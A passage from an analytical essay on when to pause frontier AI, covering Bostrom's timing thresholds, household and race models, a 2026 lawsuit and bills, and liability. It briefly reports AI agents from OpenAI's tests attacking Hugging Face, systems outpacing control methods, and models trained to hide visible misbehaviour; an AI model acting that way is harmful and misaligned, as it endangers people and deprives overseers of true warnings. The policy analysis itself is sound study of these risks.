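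These thresholds depend heavily on the assumed death rate. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.78% of the world's population. His constant annual rate of 2.5% gives the right average lifespan, but it spreads deaths evenly over time when most people die old. About a third as many people would therefore die during a short wait as his model implies. Using the actual death rate in the same formula lowers the threshold from 19% to about 6%. The correction matters less for a long wait, during which more of today's population would grow old.

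The formula also extends the citizen's row to pauses that reduce the danger gradually. The second column below shows how much a year's delay increases the chance of dying.

| Person | Extra chance of dying | Threshold if safety work halves the danger each year | Threshold if it removes a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adult | 0.1% | 0.14% | 0.9% |
| Average, at the actual death rate | 0.7% | 1% | 6% |
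| Average, at Bostrom's constant rate | 2.4% | 3.4% | 19% |
| Sick old person | 5% | 7% | 32% |

Bostrom similarly concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable. A policy that gave extra weight to the worst off would therefore favour going faster. He accepts that old people may want a delay for the sake of their grandchildren, but thinks young people's love for their parents roughly cancels this out. He also warns that people's stated preferences may not match their interests, because they hold different beliefs about how dangerous AI is. This is another reason not to infer thresholds from polls.

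Several refinements change the threshold but not the overall pattern. Discounting future years at 3% lowers the 19% threshold to about 15%. If life after a successful launch were also twice as good, the threshold would rise to about 25%, and no improvement in quality could raise it above about 34%. Bostrom also allows for people valuing an extra year less when they already expect many. Using a moderate rate from health economics for this effect lowers the limit in the now-or-never choice from 97% to about 93%.

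Adding up life-years is harder to defend as a rule for a whole society. Bostrom notes that x could stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. A launch that was certain to kill 96% of people and gave the rest 1,400 years would then pass the test, because it would raise the average from 40 years per person to 56, but few citizens would consent to it. A risk that everyone shares equally is less objectionable than a certain sacrifice of most people, yet adding up life-years gives both the same score. In a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says that other important factors would matter to an overall judgement.

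His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers learn most about a system's safety once they can study the real system, so he expects a burst of progress just after AI reaches human-level capability, followed by diminishing returns. In most of his scenarios, the best pause comes at that point and lasts from a few months to a few years. Like Alexander's plan to save a lead until the last moment, this depends on people recognising when that point has arrived.

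### Grace's case that stopping too late is worse

Katja Grace thinks stopping AI too much would do far less harm than stopping it too little. She adds that clumsy rules usually slow AI more than intended, so she counts them among the smaller mistakes. She compares people who fear never restarting to a burning person who refuses water in case they can never get warm again.

Two quantities separate her view from Bostrom's. One is how much a year of delay reduces the risk of extinction. A year's delay would lose at most 62 million lives, and that many only if successful AI would have ended death the day it arrived. Extinction would kill 8 billion people. Delay therefore saves more lives than it loses if each year cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. That threshold is probably lower in practice, because medicines take years to test and distribute, as Bostrom says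 of the systems that come just before superintelligence. Lifland, who thinks the danger is large and that a long effort could shrink it, would expect each year of delay to cut the risk by well over 0.8 points. Someone who put the total risk at 0.5% would not, because even eliminating it would be a smaller reduction than that.

The threshold also depends on the chance that a pause becomes permanent. In Bostrom's now-or-never model, a person who loses superintelligence for good loses nearly all of the 1,400 years, almost as much as in the catastrophe. So each percentage point of probability that a pause never ends raises the threshold by about one point. If Grace is right and the chance is, say, 1%, the threshold rises by about 1 point. If the collapse in investment that wolajacy expects created a 50% chance that nobody alive today would see superintelligence, the threshold would be close to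 50%.

Bostrom describes how a pause could drag on without anyone deciding to make it permanent. The people who control the launch date may never be very old or very sick, so waiting always suits them, and others with the same interests replace them before the date arrives. He thinks competition would probably prevent this unless a single actor or international body controlled the timing. Grace responds to the worry that a pause might never end by asking why people today should trust themselves so much more than their successors, who would still know what they were missing. Her argument is convincing for a pause by one company or country, but less so for a tightly enforced global ban, because there would be nobody outside the ban to show what AI could do.

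Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of his calculation, and they are its largest omission. He observes that even very long delays could be worthwhile for someone who counts them. Extinction would end our lives and prevent theirs, while a delay of a few years would barely affect them. A citizen who gives them much weight should have a threshold far below any in the tables, unless a pause threatened to deprive them of AI forever.

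### Households without shares in AI

Jones and Bostrom assume that the benefits of successful AI reach everyone. If only the owners of AI companies benefit, citizens may have reason to oppose AI that makes the world richer as a whole. Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, models this possibility in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026). He supplied the specification and the tests, and AI agents wrote most of the paper. His preface warns that the paper's result on blocking AI holds only if the risk of extinction is left out.

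The model has a typical household and a group of AI owners. The household can buy shares in listed companies, but not founders' stakes or shares in firms that are unlisted or do not exist yet. Every year there is a 1% chance of a singularity, a sudden jump in AI productivity that raises total consumption by half. If a singularity happens, there is a 70% chance that it is good for the household, whose share of consumption rises from 70% to 100%. Otherwise the household's share halves, so its consumption falls by a quarter despite the economic growth. The household can block AI by giving up 1% of its consumption forever.

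The household chooses to block AI even though the singularity would raise its consumption by 72% on average. It does so because Chen sets the household's risk aversion, the same γ as in Jones's model, at 10. On the model's scale, where the household starts at 1 and lower is better, losing a quarter of its consumption then moves it to about 13, while the good outcome can at best move it to almost 0. With a 30% chance of the loss, the average is about 4, compared with 1 if nothing changes.

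The result is sensitive to risk aversion. With γ at 4, which Chen uses to estimate share prices, the average is about 0.8, and the household welcomes AI even if blocking it costs nothing. With γ at 10, the household narrowly prefers to block AI. Under the growth and discount rates from the rest of the paper, it would pay at most about 1.2% of its consumption for this, and its threshold is about a 0.8% annual chance of a singularity. A household with a γ of 10 is very cautious, since it would accept a certain 20% cut in income to avoid a 50% chance of losing 25%.

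Extinction causes a problem in the model because every level of consumption gets a negative score and extinction gets zero, which implies that the household would rather be extinct than alive. Leaving extinction out of the example does not change the household's choice, so the point about distribution still holds at γ = 10.

If the household could trade all AI equity, its consumption would rise by half in either version, and it would have no reason to pay to block AI. Stock market listings such as the one Anthropic filed for in October 2026 make more of this equity tradable, but only for people with money to invest, and nobody can buy shares in a company that has not yet been founded.

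Government transfers could substitute for shares. In the bad version above, a 30% tax on the AI owners' consumption, with 15% of the proceeds wasted, would turn the household's 25% loss into a gain of about 10%. Chen also considers a far larger singularity that multiplies output by ten and cuts the household's share to a twentieth of its former size. The household's consumption then halves without transfers, but rises to three and a half times its former level with the same tax and 27% waste. The household decides whether to block AI before the money exists, so a transfer removes its motive only if people believe the owners will still pay once they are much richer and more powerful. A law passed beforehand would help, as would shares that people already held.

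Broad ownership of AI companies could make citizens more willing to run the risk without making AI safer. Suppose the healthy adult in the running example held $50,000 of shares in frontier AI companies. If a pause cut the shares' value by 69%, as in Bayesian Investor's central case, the adult would lose $34,500, and the threshold would rise from 0.12% to about 0.47%. Shares would compensate people for lost wages but would be worth nothing to anyone the catastrophe killed.

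### How public opinion reaches the decision

Citizens cannot pause AI themselves, so they have to act through courts, legislatures and elections. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings from the companies' own leaders. Unlike a suit for damages, it aims to stop the conduct before the harm occurs. An order against all five would also prevent them from taking one another's customers during the pause, but developers elsewhere could still take their customers.

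Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September, but it has not become law. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, a critical article in Reason (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. An outright ban applies however small the probability of catastrophe, so it sets the threshold at zero. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, which would target the warning sign and leave most uses of AI alone.

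The November midterm elections gave Democrats control of both houses from January 2027. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale (2026), reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. These issues affect the cost side of the cost–loss ratio rather than the loss from a catastrophe, because a voter who expects AI to take their job may gain income from a pause. If that gain outweighs what the delay costs them, c is negative and they should support a pause even if they think a catastrophe impossible. Chen's household has the same motive for supporting a pause.

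Support from such voters could therefore weaken if Congress dealt with jobs and household bills without limiting how fast AI advances. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But groups that campaigned for AI safety did well and industry groups did poorly, and Transformer thinks strong legislation has become much more likely. It would still need President Trump's signature, or enough votes in Congress to override a veto. Grace rejects the fear that involving the public is dangerous, while Bostrom warns that agitation for a pause could polarise opinion until careful safety policy became impossible. The midterms are weak evidence for Grace's view, since candidates from both parties raised AI and it did not become one party's issue.

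## Does a shared catastrophe restrain rivals or drive them on?

Economists who model AI races disagree about whether the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin every competitor will slow them down. Fear of retaliation has helped to stop nuclear powers from attacking one another, and many people expect fear of losing control of AI to work in a similar way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) concludes that rivals will race as if the catastrophe did not exist, however large it is. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) concludes that a high enough risk can lead competing firms to slow down without a government making them. If Tan is right, the loss l does not affect any party's decision, and persuading people that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought will not make them pause.

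### Earlier models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) is an early formal model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, in which a team can go faster by skimping on safety. In this model, more teams and more hostility between them increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, the danger also grows when teams know more about each other. Each team chooses its level of safety only once, so a team that learns how close its rival is can cut corners in response but cannot reward the rival later for being careful. The model therefore leaves open whether rivals who watch each other over time would hold each other back.

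In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when two countries can cooperate. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human cognitive work, gains A, and the other gains B. If either country accelerates, both suffer a shared loss, which represents accidents, misuse and war. If only one accelerates, the other has a chance x, below one half, of coming first.

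Suppose the rival stays at the baseline pace. Accelerating then raises a country's expected prize by

(0.5 − x) × (A − B)

and brings the shared cost with it. Both countries can therefore stay cautious if the shared cost is larger than this gain. With invented values of $10 trillion for A, $2 trillion for B and 0.3 for x, the gain is $1.6 trillion. In the running example a catastrophe costs the leading state $25 trillion, so the expected cost exceeds the gain at any probability above 6.4%.

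Below that probability, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. Above it, they are in a coordination game, in which each does best by matching the other's caution or speed. The shared loss gives a country no reason to hold back when its rival is already accelerating, because the country suffers the loss either way.

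*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, reaches a similar conclusion. Its payoffs imply that two rivals can agree to pause when the chance of catastrophe is above

W / (W + loss)

where W is the value of winning safely and the loss is the harm from a catastrophe. If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. This is another cost–loss ratio, in which the cost of a joint pause is the chance of victory that each side gives up. How bad it would be to lose the race does not affect it, although fear of losing is the usual argument against a pause. That fear matters only to a country that doubts whether its rival will stop.

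### Tan: the catastrophe cancels out

Tan thinks the RAND model describes the choice before a race begins. Once a race is under way, he argues, each player should take the rival's acceleration for granted. His own model is about the moment of deployment. Two players can deploy an AGI worth V, at a cost of I. The system is safe with probability π, which rises as safety research continues, and otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. The player who deploys first is the leader, and the follower keeps a share S of the value. Their expected payoffs are

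leader: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

follower: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π) × D, is the same in both lines. A player choosing between leading and following compares the two payoffs, so the loss cancels. Leading becomes the better choice as soon as V exceeds

V = I / ((1 − 2S) × π)

D does not appear in this threshold. It does appear once if the player instead asks whether deploying is better than a world in which nobody deploys:

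V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / ((1 − S) × π)

A planner who cares about both players counts D twice:

V = (I + 2 × (1 − π) × D) / π

The table shows the three thresholds for invented figures, assuming the system is 90% likely to be safe, deployment costs $0.9 trillion and the follower gets nothing.

| Loss to each player | Value at which a player deploys to avoid coming second | Value at which deploying pays for that player | Value at which deploying pays for both players together |
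|---|---|---|---|
| $25 trillion | $1 trillion | $3.8 trillion | $6.6 trillion |
| $250 trillion | $1 trillion | $28.8 trillion | $56.6 trillion |

Tan calls the range between the first two values the "suicide region". It runs from $1 trillion to $3.8 trillion when a catastrophe costs each player $25 trillion, and up to $28.8 trillion when the loss is ten times larger. A bigger catastrophe therefore increases the number of situations in which players deploy at an expected loss, rather than making them more careful.

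If the system is worth $2 trillion, for example, the leader expects to lose $1.6 trillion. The follower expects to lose $2.5 trillion, because it faces the same danger with no chance of the prize, so leading is better even though both expect a loss.

When players think they are more careful than their rivals, the prospect of a shared catastrophe pushes them to go faster. Tan adds a "saviour premium", equal to D multiplied by the difference between the player's own chance of building a safe system and the rival's. If a player puts its own chance at 90% and the rival's at 89%, the lowest system value at which it would deploy falls from $1 trillion to $0.72 trillion. If the difference is more than 3.6 percentage points, the player would deploy even a worthless system to keep the rival from deploying first. Dearnaley's illustration of why Anthropic should not stop alone uses a difference of 20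 points. On these assumptions, the companies most worried about catastrophe would race hardest.

### Fudenberg and Koh: firms that can slow down together

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety, which could mean alignment research or the readiness of institutions, improves at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. The danger depends on z, the distance by which the more advanced firm is ahead of safety. The hazard, or rate at which disaster strikes, is

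0 when z is zero or less

λ₀ + φ(z) when z is above zero

where λ₀ is a jump in risk as soon as a firm gets ahead of safety, and φ(z) is the extra risk that builds up as it gets further ahead. A disaster permanently ends the profits of both firms.

Until then, a firm's profit grows at a rate α when it develops at full speed and shrinks at a rate β when its rival does. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain if they advance together. If they start level with each other and with safety, they can pace, moving at speed g with no risk, or race at full speed. Each firm moves 1 − g faster when they race, so their profits grow faster by (1 − g) × (α − β).

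The hazard of a race changes as the firms get further ahead of safety. To compare racing with pacing, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing worth exactly the same:

effective hazard = 1/R − (r − α + β)

Here r is the firms' discount rate and R is the value of racing forever, per dollar of current profit. The value of pacing forever is 1 / (r − g × (α − β)). Comparing the two shows that both firms do at least as well by pacing when

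effective hazard ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β)

A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more. It loses growth from its own progress and gets no relief from the rival's, so slowing alone costs it (1 − g) × α. These two costs divide the possible levels of hazard into three regions:

- Below (1 − g) × (α − β), firms race and cannot keep up joint pacing.
- Between that value and (1 − g) × α, racing and pacing can each sustain themselves. A firm paces if it expects its rival to respond in kind, and races if it expects the rival to race regardless.
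- Above (1 − g) × α, pacing can sustain itself but permanent racing can't, because the leader would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival raced on.

Both limits are cost–loss ratios. The cost is the growth a firm gives up each year, and the loss is all of its future profit, which is set to 1. The two limits differ by (1 − g) × β, the cost of a rival's progress, so the middle region exists because of business stealing.

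The table uses invented growth rates, with α at 60% a year and β at 40%. Each range is a yearly effective hazard.

| Speed of safety progress | Racing only | Racing or pacing | Pacing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of full speed | below 15% | 15% to 45% | above 45% |
| Half of full speed | below 10% | 10% to 30% | above 30% |
| Three-quarters of full speed | below 5% | 5% to 15% | above 15% |

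Faster safety progress makes pacing easier because a firm that keeps level with safety gives up less growth, but it does not rule out a race. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard rises in proportion to the firms' distance from safety, racing can sustain itself even if safety improves almost as fast as firms can develop.

Patience also helps, but only if the hazard grows as firms get further ahead of safety, because a patient firm gives more weight to the higher risks that come later in a race. If the hazard is the same at any distance, patience doesn't change the limits.

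Rivals who would have paced at the start may also keep racing once they are far enough ahead of safety. Suppose safety improves half as fast as capabilities do at full speed, the hazard is 20% a year however far capabilities are ahead of safety, and firms discount future profits at 25% a year. If capabilities start level with safety, pacing is worth 6.7 years of current profit and racing is worth 4. If safety would need more than about two years to catch up, racing is worth more, because firms that waited would gain no growth in the meantime and would still face the danger from their existing systems.

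Secrecy makes pacing harder. Firms often have more capable models internally than the ones they sell, and Fudenberg and Koh consider what happens if a rival sees new capabilities only when a firm deploys them. A firm could secretly speed up, build a lead during the delay, and keep some of it after the rival noticed. On the same invented figures, firms could sustain pacing with a delay of up to about 3.7 years if the hazard was 20% a year, but only eight months if it was 12%. With a hazard above the upper limit, firms can sustain pacing whatever the delay. Outside evaluators who could see internal models would shorten the delay, and Anthropic has committed to giving them access.

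The model probably overstates the temptation to cheat, because it assumes that hidden models cause no danger until they are deployed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from OpenAI's tests, so a firm that raced in secret would face some of the danger before it earned any profit.

### What the disagreement comes down to

The models disagree partly because Tan increases the size of the loss, while Fudenberg and Koh increase its probability. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster always costs a firm its future profits and nothing more, so l is fixed. Probability has some effect in Tan's model too, because a catastrophe destroys the prize. If the chance of catastrophe rose from 10% to 30% in the example above, the value at which players deploy would rise from $1 trillion to $1.3 trillion. But the value at which deploying pays for the player would rise from $3.8 trillion to $12 trillion,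 so most of the extra danger still would not deter anyone.

The models differ mainly in how the risk changes when one party stops. In Tan's model, a player who waits faces the same catastrophe as one who deploys, because the rival deploys instead. The effectiveness of a lone pause, e, is therefore zero, and no loss is large enough to justify pausing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the most advanced firm, so a pause by the leader reduces it until the follower catches up, but a pause by the follower does not reduce it while the leader continues.

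Tan's conclusion therefore depends on the rival deploying anyway. If neither player deploys, neither gains nor loses anything, which is better than the leader's expected loss of $1.6 trillion. A player in the suicide region who is sure that the rival will wait should wait too. With Tan's payoffs, the region is thus a coordination game like the one in the RAND report. The catastrophe cancels out of a player's decision if the rival will deploy regardless, but it counts in full if the rival will wait when the player does.

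*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls this situation between states a "trust dilemma". The belief that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage makes coming second look unacceptable, but Katzke and Futerman add that anyone who holds this belief should also expect a race for superintelligence to raise the risk of war between great powers.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a middle case, in which three companies race and the other two slow down somewhat when one holds back. In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if all three race fully. If one company cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If a common rule holds all three to the same low level, the risk falls to 6%. The share of the risk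 removed, e, is therefore 0.24 when one company cuts back alone, well below the 0.64 in *Agreements Have a Clock*, and 0.92 under the common rule. The developer in the running example, whose threshold is 11.4% for a pause that removes all of the danger, would stop alone only if the probability of catastrophe were above 48%.

Gan also calculates that a racing company would accept one more month of delay only if the month cut the cumulative hazard by 8.3 points, compared with 0.25 points under a common rule. Of the 8.3 points, 7.5 come from the commercial prize for arriving early and only 0.5 from ignoring the danger to the other companies. These figures assume that full racing has a 75% chance of catastrophe. At 25%, the company would demand only 1.7 points, and on average ignoring the danger to others explains more of the extra risk than the prize does. Because Gan chose the strength of the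 prize to make the model's companies race at an assumed speed, these results show how a race could work but don't measure the real one.

Gan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about the effect of better safety research. In Gan's model, companies respond to safer technology by going faster. When safety research becomes 25% more productive, they raise their capability research from 50% to 61% of computing power, which cancels about a quarter of the reduction in risk. Each company picks one pace and keeps to it, so none can slow down in response to a rival's restraint. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can, which is why better safety research helps them cooperate.

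#### Whether a pause can be undone

In Tan's model, deployment ends the game, so a player who waits cannot respond if a rival deploys. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm can pause and restart at any time. This lowers c, because a firm whose rival stops pausing can resume racing before it has lost much. It also gives the rival a reason to keep pausing, since stopping would start a race that leaves both worse off. Irving's trial pause relies on the same freedom to restart.

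A pause that nobody can undo works differently. In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that a firm that stops never restarts and that the danger comes only from pushing the technology further. If firms see each other's decisions immediately, they stop no later than the point where one more step would add proportionally less to a firm's profit than to the risk of disaster, even if the rival stood still. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and want to stop too.

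Slow or unreliable information can destroy this result. If firms learn of a rival's stop only after a long delay, both may race until disaster strikes. Faster detection rules out endless racing, but each firm then prefers to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. When firms also suspect that the rival might be the kind that never stops, the outcome depends on trust:

- With little trust, they race until disaster.
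- With moderate trust, they may stop at once or never.
- With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

Better monitoring can make things worse at moderate levels of trust, because each side loses less by waiting for the other. It helps again once detection is fast enough.

For a company deciding whether to stop first, a permanent stop has a higher c than a trial pause, but it may do more to persuade rivals to follow if they believe it is permanent. Rivals may wait for a trial pause to end.

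#### How much the runner-up keeps

Tan assumes that the follower gets almost nothing, since the first AGI would let its owner dominate every field. His result weakens as the follower's share rises. In the example, players deploy at $1 trillion if the follower gets nothing, at $1.7 trillion if it gets 20%, and at $5 trillion if it gets 40%. At about 42%, the suicide region disappears. A larger share lowers c, because a party that would lose less by coming second gives up less by waiting. Tan therefore proposes sharing the prize and making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable.

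In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rival's lead cuts the follower's profit, but the follower can catch up and never loses everything. Gan's model lies between the two, since a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of winning the prize against any one rival by 2.5. If a head start counted for half as much, the companies would use 8% of their computing power for capability research instead of 50%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 49%. If it counted for twice as much, they would use 95%, and the risk would rise to 81%.

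*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If that is right, a country that races because it fears its opponents will do so makes that outcome more likely.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows both the prize and the loss to vary. Two states choose between racing, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing to make their systems as safe as possible. When the loss is small compared with the prize, both race. When it is larger, they face a coordination game. When it is very large, each pauses even if the other races, which is the opposite of Tan's conclusion. Pausing slows a state but doesn't remove it from the contest, so it may still come first with a safe system. Pausing also reduces the risk.

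In the fourth case, the leading state pauses and the trailing one sees a chance to overtake. Tan raises a similar danger when discussing monitoring. Early in a race, if each side can see that the other is far from deployment, both have room to be careful. Later, a laggard that sees its rival about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system first.

### Would a smaller disaster slow the race?

Tan expects that a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", would not make rivals cooperate. Others expect it to frighten governments and companies into cooperating, and so do for AI what Chernobyl did for nuclear power. A disaster may convince players that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought, but Tan's deployment threshold does not depend on the catastrophe's size. If each player also believes itself more careful than its rival, the disaster increases the saviour premium and speeds up the race.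 Tan makes an exception for a disaster severe enough to make governments change the payoffs.

This argument assumes that players learn only about the size of the loss. They would also learn about its probability from a real accident, and that can matter a great deal in Fudenberg and Koh's model. With safety improving at half of full speed, an accident that raised the estimated hazard from 8% to 12% a year would make joint pacing newly possible. Racing would remain possible too, so the accident alone would not bring about a slowdown. An accident that raised the estimate to 35% would rule out permanent racing.

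In the range where both outcomes are possible, what firms believe about one another matters most. A public accident could help because every firm would see it and know that the others had seen it. A scare known only inside one company would have much less effect, since rivals would have no reason to expect that company to slow down. Abraham and colleagues similarly conclude that countries need a shared assessment of the danger, and ways to check each other's conduct, before aligned interests can produce cooperation.

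The attack on Hugging Face was a small warning shot of this kind. It helped prompt the developers' calls for a joint slowdown in September, but none of them offered to stop alone. This is evidence that danger changes what competitors want, but only weak evidence that it changes what they do. Amodei's other reason for alarm was faster AI progress, so the attack may not have been decisive.

### What the evidence can settle

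The most useful evidence would be how rivals respond when one company slows down. If they keep their pace or speed up, e is close to zero and Tan's model fits. If they slow down too, Fudenberg and Koh's fits better. Anthropic's pretraining delay could serve as a test if outsiders can see how much computing power rivals devote to capability research during and after it. The test is weak, though, because six weeks may be too short for rivals to react.

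In both a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game, each side prefers a joint pause to a joint race. Only in a coordination game would a company keep its pause once it was sure that the others had stopped, so asking whether it would do so could distinguish the two games. Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that comes close to asking this. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so". Amodei said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Their answers fit a coordination game, as does the support for pacing in September. But a company that intended to cheat would say the same thing, so the answers are much weaker evidence than an inspection would be.

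Companies have since shown little sign of a joint slowdown. On 29 September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal safety controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Gan points out that it sets no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI, so each still gains as much from speeding up. Even when a quarter of all computing power goes to safety in Gan's model, five times the usual share, racing companies face a 54% risk, against 4% under a common limit on research. The accord suggests that the companies find it easier to agree on safety checks than on speed. This fits Tan's account, but it could also mean that the companies have not yet found a way to trust one another.

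Anthropic's sales grew more slowly, but still grew, when its models compared less well with rivals', which suggests that Tan's assumption of a follower's share near zero does not describe today's market. It could still describe the race to superintelligence, where the first system might let its owner block all the others. Nobody can observe that prize in advance, so fear that a rival will win it can keep a race going even if the prize turns out not to exist.

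In the incidents of 2026, danger also grew during testing and internal use, as the most advanced systems improved faster than the methods for controlling them. This pattern is closer to the hazard in Fudenberg and Koh's model than to a single decision to deploy. Companies have survived these incidents and seen how others reacted, so they have had chances to adjust that Tan's players lack. For companies, the evidence so far points to the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the danger is high enough that they would prefer a joint slowdown but not high enough that any of them would slow down alone.

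There is less reason to think that governments are in the same position. Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins" implies that the follower gets nothing. Better evidence on whether a country could recover from second place might therefore change American policy more than a higher estimate of the harm from a catastrophe would. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND analysis, Root (2026) finds that conditions for cooperation could emerge once a model of the race includes risks that accumulate over time. Washington and Beijing would each have to believe that the other was also taking those risks into account.

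## Can law and insurance put the loss on developers?

Competitors may keep racing even when all of them fear the result, because each expects the others to carry on. Law can change a developer's incentives even if rivals don't trust one another. Courts can make a developer pay for harm, governments can charge it in advance for the risk it creates, and regulators can forbid it to proceed without permission. Liability for harm is the oldest of these tools, but it is limited by how much money the company has.

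### How far damages can lower the threshold

In the running example, whose figures are invented, the developer is worth $1.75 trillion and would lose $0.2 trillion by pausing. Its 11.4% threshold assumes that a catastrophe would wipe out its entire value. But if people survived and no court made the company pay, it might lose only the trust of some customers and investors. If that cost it $0.3 trillion, its threshold for a pause that removed the whole danger would be 0.2 / 0.3, or 67%.

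Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, raises the developer's loss, l. The table shows how much this helps when a pause removes all of the danger and when it removes 64%, as happens when the leader pauses alone in *Agreements Have a Clock*.

| What the firm would lose in a catastrophe | Threshold if the pause removes all of the danger | Threshold if it removes 64% |
|---|---|---|
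| $0.3 trillion (reputation only) | 67% | none (104%) |
| $0.8 trillion (reputation and $0.5 trillion in damages) | 25% | 39% |
| $1.75 trillion (everything it owns) | 11.4% | 18% |

The table stops at 11.4% because damages of $1.45 trillion would bankrupt the firm. A larger award would not change its decision, and the victims of a $100 trillion catastrophe would recover about 1.5% of their losses. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court could order. Such a party has too little reason to be careful, since it ignores any harm beyond what it owns.

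Under full liability, a firm that could remove all of the danger by pausing should do so once the probability of disaster reaches the share of its own value that it would lose by pausing. A large, diversified company that would lose 2% of its value should pause at a probability of 2%. A start-up whose investors would leave if it stopped might lose 90% of its value, so it would carry on until the probability reached 90%. Liability therefore has the least effect on the companies that depend most on continuing development.

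To stop at the world's threshold of 1%, the developer in the example would have to face a loss of $20 trillion, more than 11 times what the company is worth. This is less than the full $100 trillion loss because the developer bears only a fifth of the cost of a global pause. If it were liable for the full amount and could somehow pay it, it would stop at 0.2%, which is too early for the world as a whole.

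Damages work much better for smaller disasters. If a swarm of AI agents did $300 billion of damage, the firm could pay in full, so it would have good reason to prevent the attack. Many precautions are far cheaper than a pause. The firm would gain from a $1 billion testing programme if it cut the probability of such an attack by more than a third of a percentage point.

If a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue, and the company would already have lost everything, so liability could not add to its loss. Liability can lower the company's threshold only through disasters that leave the courts working and would otherwise leave the company in business. Even then, victims would have to show whose system caused the harm, which could be difficult if models from several developers were running on the same networks. If victims had a 50% chance of winning everything the company owned,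 its expected loss would be about $1 trillion and its threshold about 20%.

### Damages for accidents that could have been worse

Some legal scholars would get around this limit by making developers pay more for smaller accidents. Suppose an AI system causes harm that its developer can afford to pay for, but the same fault could have caused a catastrophe. A court could award punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victims, based on how bad the outcome could have been. The developer would then pay for some of the risk of catastrophe while courts could still enforce payment.

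Suppose a pause would prevent both the catastrophe and the smaller accidents, and the firm could suffer either but not both. If accidents are n times as likely as the catastrophe and each costs the firm d, its threshold is 0.2 / (1.75 + n × d), with amounts in trillions of dollars.

| Accidents for each catastrophe | Cost to the firm of each accident | Firm's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.4% |
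| 10 | $0.1 trillion | 7.3% |
| 10 | $0.5 trillion | 3.0% |
| 10 | $1.75 trillion | 1.0% |

The payments in the last row lower the company's threshold to society's without exceeding the company's value. But they would bankrupt the company over an accident that may have done little harm, and courts would be reluctant to go that far. American courts rarely uphold punitive damages of more than about nine times the compensation, so an accident that did $10 billion of harm might cost the company $100 billion in total. That would lower its threshold only to 7.3%.

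The court would also have to estimate how much worse the accident could have been. When agents from OpenAI's tests attacked Hugging Face, Amodei saw a warning of a future swarm that could take over the internet. A defence lawyer could describe the same event as an ordinary break-in. To choose between these accounts, a judge or jury would need an estimate of p, the probability of catastrophe, which experts dispute.

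Heavy damages for small accidents could also give a developer a strong reason to hide an accident that might bankrupt it. The developer might train its models to avoid visible misbehaviour without correcting the underlying fault, which would reduce the warnings but not the chance of catastrophe. If the first serious accident is the catastrophe itself, this kind of liability never takes effect.

### Insurance and pooled cover

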